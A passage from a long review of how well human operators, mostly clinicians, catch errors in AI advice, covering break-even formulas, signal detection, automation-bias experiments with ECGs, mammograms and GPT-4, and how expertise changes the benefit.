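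Above that threshold, a worker who knows the error rate and minimises total time checks for about 16 minutes if 20% of drafts are defective, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. He finds roughly 96% of the defects in the first case and 58% in the second, so defects escape in 0.85% of drafts either way. A better system therefore saves him time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts with escaped defects, until it is good enough for him to stop checking. His *h* measured on one system doesn't carry over to another, because he spends less time checking when defects are rarer.

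A lay user may stop checking too early. According to the model, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 once escaped defects are counted. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the worker would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors, which few lay users will do. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so it remains theoretical for people, but it explains how someone can reasonably feel that a tool saves time when it loses them time overall.

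### Suspicion and the ability to tell right from wrong

An operator cannot choose *h* and *f* separately. If he becomes more suspicious, he rejects more of both the wrong outputs and the right ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this with signal detection theory, which separates an operator's sensitivity (how well he can detect errors) from his response bias (how readily he reports an error on given evidence).

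In the standard version of the theory, each output gives the operator some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and he rejects everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The illustrative doctor has a sensitivity of 1.64 if every correct output he rejects gets a wrong replacement. The lay user's sensitivity is about 0.36, and someone who rejects outputs at random has a sensitivity of zero.

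The table keeps the doctor's sensitivity at 1.64 and his replacement rate at 80%, and changes only how suspicious he is.

| Doctor's attitude | Wrong outputs rejected (h) | Right outputs spoiled (f) | Result with an 80% accurate system | Result with a 98% accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 80% | 21% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| Reluctant to override | 25% | 1% | 83.2% | 97.4% |
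| Overrides only when almost certain | 7% | 0.1% | 81.1% | 98.0% |

Telling this doctor to be more critical would make the results worse with either system. With the 98% accurate system, he avoids doing harm only by almost never intervening. To do much better, he would need greater sensitivity, which might come from seeing the patient, getting another test result or knowing more about the disease.

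Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this account to write an accuracy formula for a person who forms his own judgement before seeing the AI's. For yes-or-no questions, if *p* is the person's accuracy alone, their formula is the one above with

f = (1 − p) × (share of right contrary advice that he rejects)

h·c = p × (share of wrong contrary advice that he rejects)

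Expertise therefore helps in two ways. Someone who is usually right on his own rejects correct advice less often, and he is more likely to know the right answer when the advice is wrong. The formula assumes that his errors are independent of the system's, which is optimistic if the same cases are difficult for both.

The researchers applied it to ten sets of data with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected so much of the wrong advice mostly because they were sticking to their first opinion, and they rejected 66% of the right advice too. Those averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4, not much better than the illustrative lay user's.

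Berger and colleagues tested an alternative to showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When the researchers recombined existing judgements in this way, accuracy was on average 4.45 points higher than when people were shown the advice. The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

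The method also needs people who can do the task. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. In some comparisons on that task, the method did worse than giving them advice with an explanation. For patients diagnosing themselves, a tie-breaking vote from another patient would probably not help much. But a scarce specialist could settle the disputed cases and leave the others to less experienced colleagues.

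### Better than the person or better than the system

The break-even calculation compares an operator using the system against the system alone. Medical informatics has traditionally used the unassisted person as the baseline instead. Friedman (2009), in *A “Fundamental Theorem” of Biomedical Informatics*, proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted.

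A doctor who is right 85% of the time alone and 93.9% of the time with a program satisfies Friedman's theorem, even if the program alone would be right 98% of the time. A lay user may satisfy it by a wider margin. If he would choose the right treatment 40% of the time alone, following a program that is 80% accurate doubles his chances, although he contributes nothing as a check. Defenders of public access are comparing the lay user with the program to the same user without it.

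Friedman's statement is not a mathematical theorem, and it can fail. Hunter (2010), in *Enhancing Friedman's “Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics”*, lists three corollaries that Friedman attached to it. One is that informatics is more about people than technology. Another is that the resource must contain something the person does not already know, which favours less expert operators because they have more to learn from it. The last is that whether the theorem holds depends on the interaction between person and resource, so a lay user who enters his case badly may end up worse off than if he had not consulted the program.

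Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, make the bolder claim that a learning biomedical ecosystem that continuously optimises human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone. They present no new data, and their claim depends mostly on the words "continuously optimises", because a system that did this would drop any human check that made results worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports from earlier research that human-AI teams often do worse than either the human or the AI alone, and are more likely to beat both when the human is the better of the two.

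Requiring a human and a system together to outperform either alone may also be too strict a test of whether the human is useful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting individual errors is harder, and doing better together than either could alone is the hardest. A doctor who would fail the break-even test on ordinary cases may still be needed when the program stops working.

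### What expertise supplies and what it does not

The formula treats the operator's rates as given. Sterz, Hermanns and their co-authors consider what has to be true of the operator and the workplace for those rates to be any good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he meets four conditions:

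- Causal power: he can actually change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: he knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: he can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to do the job properly.

They say domain expertise helps mainly by improving epistemic access. An experienced physician is more likely to know when a diagnosis is wrong, which raises *h*, and to know the right one, which raises *c*. But epistemic access also includes understanding what the system is doing and how to intervene, which a medical degree does not teach.

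Even a doctor who knows both the medicine and the program may lack the facts of the case. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If evidence is available for 80% of errors, and the operator notices it for 80% of those and interprets it correctly for 80% of the ones he notices, he will recognise only about half of all errors. Expertise helps most with interpretation, but it cannot supply a laboratory result that the software doesn't display.

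Expertise sometimes adds causal power, for example when the operator needs a particular skill to take over from the machine. Otherwise, causal power depends on the employer and the designer. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the human's decisions by default. An expert whose rejections change nothing has an *h* of effectively zero, even if he spots every error.

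They do not list expertise as a source of self-control or fitting intentions. A specialist at the end of a night shift knows as much medicine as he did at the start, but he may be unable to concentrate on a screen. A reliable system makes this worse, because when its advice is nearly always right, it is reasonable to attend to other work, and that habit can turn into carelessness.

An operator can have the wrong intentions without malice. If a doctor has to file a report every time he overrides the program, he may accept doubtful advice to avoid explaining himself. An operator in a badly designed job may override good outputs to feel needed, which raises *f*. Sterz and colleagues also describe a manager who has to choose the best job candidates and make sure the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties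 conflict, and knowing more about recruitment will not resolve that.

Lay users often have an advantage here. Few people care more about the outcome than the patient, and he can usually refuse a treatment by not taking it. He mainly lacks epistemic access, along with the power to obtain a better treatment, since he cannot prescribe himself the right antibiotic.

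## Experiments with professionals who receive right and wrong advice

These calculations used an invented doctor with invented rates. Researchers estimate real rates by giving professionals cases with known answers, along with advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others. A few also measure how the system performs alone to see whether the professional improves on it.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

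An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The machine that records it often also prints an interpretation, so doctors were getting automatic advice on ECGs long before language models existed. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) used the ECG as their example of how a decision aid can introduce errors into a doctor's reading.

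Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents (doctors training in a specialty) the same ECG, some with a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no detectable effect on how residents read the ECG, but it did affect the treatment they chose. Of the residents who saw it, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing that the heart muscle was short of blood, the figures were 54% and 25%.

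If the researchers had looked only at how the residents read the ECG, they would have concluded that the error was harmless. A doctor can apparently keep to his own reading and still let the printed one influence what he does next. Researchers therefore have to measure *h* from the operator's final decision. They would also need more than one ECG to tell how large the effect usually is.

### A model with a built-in bias

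*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

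The first two cases came without AI advice, as a baseline. The next six came with a model's estimates for the three diseases. Three of those six cases used a standard model, and the other three used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each estimate.

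| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The clinicians reached 73% without help but fell well below this when the advice was biased. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out a disease that the patient does not have. This suggests that clinicians often diagnosed a disease because the model had wrongly proposed it.

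The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the changes in the table. Neither easily explains the gap of about 14 points between the standard and biased models, since the clinicians saw both in the same block of six cases.

A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced a much larger drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.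 Less experienced radiologists did even worse when the suggestion was wrong.

At those rates, a very experienced radiologist would get about 71% of the 40 mammograms right. Someone who knew nothing about mammograms and accepted every suggestion would get 70%. The radiologist would correct five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions but wrongly reject about five of the 28 right ones.

### What explanations add

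The explanations in Jabbour's experiment were heat maps, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used for its estimate. The biased models highlighted parts unrelated to the disease. A model that based its estimate on the patient's age, for example, highlighted low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. With the biased models, accuracy fell 2.3 points less among clinicians who saw the explanations than among those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

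The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful benefit remains possible. But a heat map gives a clinician less to disagree with than the rules MYCIN displayed, because it highlights the patch of bone that influenced the model's output without explaining why it did.

Heat maps of this kind did little to improve specialists' accuracy either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions behind each prediction. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

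Language models can give explanations in sentences, which ought to be easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. They each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed their diagnoses in their own words. A control group worked without AI. The other radiologists saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left in the errors GPT-4 made and added none of their own.

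| Format of advice | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over control (points) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation, as well as the diagnosis, was right. Radiologists may reach GPT-4's diagnosis independently, so the last two columns somewhat overstate how often they followed its advice.

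The list misled radiologists most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the radiologist stops thinking of others. The format is attractive to designers because it resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors write for themselves.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation repeated the model's wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw the full reasoning. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, so the step-by-step group received better advice. These radiologists also accepted slightly more of its right answers. But they accepted a right diagnosis just as readily when the reasoning behind it was wrong, so they may not have been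 checking the reasoning closely.

The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Its advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. This is a strict test because it excludes cases where the format changed the model's answer. Step-by-step reasoning is probably worth having, but this experiment gives little reason to think that it makes wrong advice easier to detect.

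### The professional against the system alone

GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment, including the group that benefited from its step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how this can happen even though the radiologists rejected most of the wrong advice.

In 100 cases, the step-by-step advice would be right in 80. The radiologists would give the same diagnosis in 73 to 75 of those and get the other five to seven wrong. They would depart from the advice in about 14 of the 20 cases in which it was wrong. To match GPT-4, they would need to diagnose five to seven of those 14 correctly, and they evidently managed fewer. These radiologists were fairly good at noticing when the advice was wrong, but they often did not find the right diagnosis themselves.

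*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial of GPT-4 in which Goh and colleagues found a similar gap. Fifty physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, 24 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their choice of next steps. All the physicians could use conventional reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

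The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, which was also not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and so about 14 points higher than those with it.

Some researchers have suggested that the physicians lacked skill in questioning the model. If so, many of them never saw the advice GPT-4 could give. This cannot fully explain why assisted professionals did worse than the model, because Spitzer's radiologists received finished advice without writing any prompts and still did worse than the model that produced it.

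Goh and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a trial on managing patients' care, in which physicians received information about each case in stages. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, describes the improvement in physicians' performance in that trial as modest. Access to a language model can therefore help physicians, but the benefit depends on the task and is smaller than the model's own scores would suggest.

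Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

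Combining humans with the AI produced better results than the humans alone when the humans outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is roughly what the break-even calculation predicts. Domain experts therefore have an advantage as operators in fields where they still outperform the system, but they may lose it as systems improve, even though they know as much as before.

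Most of the systems in those experiments produced a prediction or a classification rather than generating text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 suitable papers, which contained 1,955 results and had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

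People with generative AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall is larger than the 2024 estimate, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure may not have changed.

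In the newer experiments, AI improved people's performance most when it was better than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which came from comparing the person and AI together with the better of the two, rather than with the person alone.

The pooled figures cover many kinds of people and tasks, so the averages don't measure trained professionals specifically. Results varied widely between experiments, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to benefit less than other participants. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

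### Warning lights and divided work

Training is an obvious remedy for automation bias. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure the bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and compared faulty recommendations with error-free ones. The physicians had trained in AI and could choose whether to use the model.

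The same team then tested a way of helping such physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations, and the researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of them.

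One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers averaged the assessments of three language models from different families to produce these ratings. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

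All the physicians had trained in AI, so the training had left room for improvement. The traffic light indicated which recommendations to distrust, which general training cannot do. McCarthy expected the operator to know the system's limits, but here other programs supplied part of that knowledge. Every physician in the second group received both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

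Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the light to detect. There was no reason for the other three models to give the same wrong answer that a researcher had inserted into ChatGPT's response. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own because the case is difficult, the other models may make it too, and the light would then wrongly reassure the physician. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a model from a second family to audit the agents in their project, acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

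Another approach is to give the human and the AI different parts of the task. QMR was an early example. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over humans alone and better results relative to whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. The division of labour may not have caused this difference, because the researchers did not assign experiments to one arrangement or the other, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit collaboration for other reasons. The same caution applies to their finding that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

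Designers must also choose when the advice appears. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. However, a doctor who sees the advice first has no independent opinion to compare it with. Early advice is therefore likely to help more when it is right and mislead more when it is wrong, so its value depends on the system's error rate. Berger and colleagues' method, in which a second person settles disagreements, avoids this trade-off.

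### From written cases to real patients

Most of these professionals did not meet patients during the experiments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of diagnostic help from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Some older experiments with other kinds of AI were even more restrictive. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors read cases from a booklet, had at most two minutes for each, and could not return to an earlier one.

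A doctor who doubts the advice in a written case cannot question the patient again, repeat the examination or order another test. In practice, doctors do all of these things, and the results may expose an error that nobody could have detected from the initial notes. Written cases may therefore make professionals look worse at catching errors than they are. But experiments may also make them look better, because participants know they are being assessed and are not looking after other patients at the same time.

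Written cases also make the system look better than it would in practice. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 "alone" worked from a description that a competent person had prepared, as MYCIN did in the meningitis trial. GPT-4's 16-point lead shows that it reasoned better than the physicians from well-chosen facts. A hospital could not reproduce that result simply by removing the physician, because somebody would still have to collect the facts. The trial gives much stronger reason to doubt the physician's value in judging the finished answer than in describing the case.

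*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied a setting closer to practice, in which physicians received spoken suggestions while interviewing a simulated patient. It too reports a sign of overreliance, so the problem does not seem limited to advice given with a finished case.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, provides good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. Copying should have made their clinical notes differ from those of doctors who worked without the chatbot, but a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results do not establish that the doctors caught the chatbot's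 errors, because doctors who ignored it would have left the same kind of notes.

Another objection is that the advice in these experiments is wrong so often that a hospital would be unlikely to keep the software that gave it. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's 2026 trial were faulty, and half of Jabbour's cases with AI advice used a biased model. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis in eight of 16 cases.

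The total harm depends on how often the model's predictions are biased. In Jabbour's experiment, a standard model without explanations added 2.9 points and a biased one subtracted 11.3. If those effects stayed the same in practice, clinicians would gain overall as long as less than about a fifth of the predictions they saw were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about a third.

But the effects may differ when errors are rare, because people then tend to check less carefully. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined ordinary primary care in one region of Sweden. ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them, or 9%, a much lower error rate than in most of the experiments. Physicians failed to correct 36 of the 89 errors, or about 40%, and 12 patients were given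 anti-clotting drugs they did not need. The study relied on patient records and covered only one program, so other clinics may do better or worse.

Professionals in the experiments also had little practice with the tool. Jabbour's clinicians saw the models' predictions for only six patients, hardly enough to learn that one model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in elderly patients. With a few months of use, they might have noticed the pattern and developed the understanding of limitations that McCarthy had in mind. The 2026 study of simulated consultations mentions recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI.

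But practice does not always make an operator more alert. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the eleventh. A doctor who uses good software every day has the same experience over hundreds of cases. Doctors learn where the software fails only if they later discover which answers were wrong, and those who accept a mistaken diagnosis and send the patient home may never find out.

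## Experiments comparing experts with less expert users

McCarthy tolerated MYCIN's blind spots because he expected its operator to know medicine. Researchers can test whether the operator's expertise matters by giving the same system to people with different amounts of it. An average for "radiologists" or "clinicians" can obscure the effect because it combines people of very different ability. The experiments described here are all medical, and their least expert participants are usually students or junior doctors, so they compare degrees of medical expertise rather than doctors with patients.

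Three results of such an experiment are easily confused: who gains most from right advice, who loses most from wrong advice, and who is most accurate in the end. Suppose a specialist diagnoses 85% of cases correctly without help and a student diagnoses 50%. If both always followed perfect advice, the specialist would gain 15 points and the student 50, and both would reach 100%. If both always followed wrong advice, the specialist would lose 85 points and the student 50. A specialist therefore has less to gain from a program and more to lose, unless he is better than the student at telling right advice from wrong.

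### Gains from advice that is mostly right

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested QMR and a similar program, ILIAD, on 216 people at three academic medical centres. The participants were split equally among faculty in internal medicine, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases drawn from real patients, listing possible diagnoses first without a program and then with one. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases without a program and 45.4% with one. Students improved more than residents and faculty, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

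The consultations also made some diagnoses worse. In 12% of cases the right diagnosis appeared on the list only after the consultation, but in 6% it dropped off the list. The experiment had no group that looked at the cases twice without consulting the system, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases.

Students also seemed to benefit more than consultants from ISABEL, a program that reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have overlooked. According to *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, ISABEL prompted students to add 44 clinically important diagnoses and consultants to add 26, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody deleted an important diagnosis after using ISABEL, but participants dropped 64 important tests and 34 important treatment steps they had planned.

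*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, with 38 general practitioners. Participants sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, first alone and then with help from a neural network. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each category. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

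People with more experience gained less from the probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.18. Experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in benefit, so it is a poor predictor of how much the network will help a particular person.

A later paper, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, tested a skin model called PanDerm with 41 clinicians and found that gains in accuracy varied more with competence. Accuracy rose by 17% for clinicians with low competence, 12% for those with medium competence and 6% for those with high competence.

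Results from radiology are less consistent. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest imaging, cites some experiments in which the least experienced physicians gained most and others in which the most experienced did. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviews 13 studies with results for individual readers. In several, the less experienced readers gained more, but many studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, so the differences may partly reflect the individuals rather than their experience. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, accuracy over 240 readings was 75.4% without AI assistance and 78.3% with it, an overall gain that was not significant. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

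In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts how much a radiologist benefits from AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without a model's estimates. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist improved by 1.4 points and another got worse by 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve, either separately or together.

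The average benefit in this experiment was close to zero, which left little for experience to predict. But even after Yu and colleagues adjusted for measurement error, the half of the radiologists who benefited more gained about 0.5 points, and the other half lost about 0.4. Something other than seniority must explain this difference. Experience may also matter less among qualified radiologists than across a range from new general practitioners to veteran dermatologists.

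Yu and colleagues also showed how researchers can wrongly conclude that weak readers gain most from AI. Suppose a radiologist misreads an X-ray through bad luck. He will probably do better the second time, with or without AI. If researchers use his first reading both to classify him as weak and as the baseline for his improvement, the AI will appear to have helped a weak reader. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made this mistake, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly 0.36 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

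This problem does not affect studies that group people by job title or years of practice, because neither depends on luck during the test. It therefore does not explain why students gained most in Friedman's experiment or why experienced people gained less in Tschandl's.

### Losses from wrong advice

The mammogram experiment with the invented AI product gives the clearest results by level of experience. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how often inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating after a right suggestion and after a wrong one. These figures are enough to calculate the quantities in the break-even formula.

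| Radiologists | Right suggestions changed to a wrong rating (f) | Wrong suggestions changed to the right rating (h·c) | Accuracy on the 40 test mammograms | Break-even error rate of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

Experience made little difference to how often radiologists replaced a correct AI suggestion with a wrong answer, but the very experienced corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced. McCarthy would have predicted roughly this result, though even the very experienced failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said it was surprising that the AI had adversely affected even highly experienced radiologists.

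Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, and only the very experienced radiologists matched that. The choice of operator affects overall accuracy less as the system improves. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the very experienced would be about 4 percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced, compared with nearly 10 in the experiment.

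Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher category than the correct one. In a clinic, this would probably lead to women having further tests they do not need.

A small brain-scan experiment found a similar gradient. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The very experienced readers appeared unaffected, but there were only a handful of them, and the larger mammogram experiment gives no reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

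Tschandl and his team also tested faulty advice. When the network's top diagnosis was correct, they switched the probabilities to favour a random wrong one. Among 155 people who saw both kinds of advice, the median result was a gain of 9.5 points with the normal network and a loss of 6.3 with the faulty one. The loss appeared at every level of experience, including among the 14 people with more than ten years. The participants knew that no patient depended on their answers. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that they turned the task into an online game to attract as many experts as possible.

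Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients and received accurate advice for six and inaccurate advice for two.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
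| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |

These shares imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time after wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% of the time. Radiologists were more accurate with both accurate and inaccurate advice, but the quality of the advice affected the two groups almost equally. Radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better.

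Gaube and colleagues labelled some advice as coming from an AI and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist, though human experts had written all of it. The labels made no significant difference to diagnoses. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to agree with any plausible advice, including a colleague's.

One analysis suggests that computer aids can hinder the best mammogram readers most. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, both with and without a program that marks suspicious areas. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average, and no evidence that the program affected able and less able readers differently.

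Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's unaided skill as the percentage of women with cancer the reader recalled for tests minus the percentage of healthy women the reader recalled. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points. The six most skilled readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points.

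Without the program, the six best readers found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. With it, they found about 26% and lost their whole advantage. The program had failed to mark most of these cancers. Readers may take the lack of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to find, and the best readers had more correct findings to lose.

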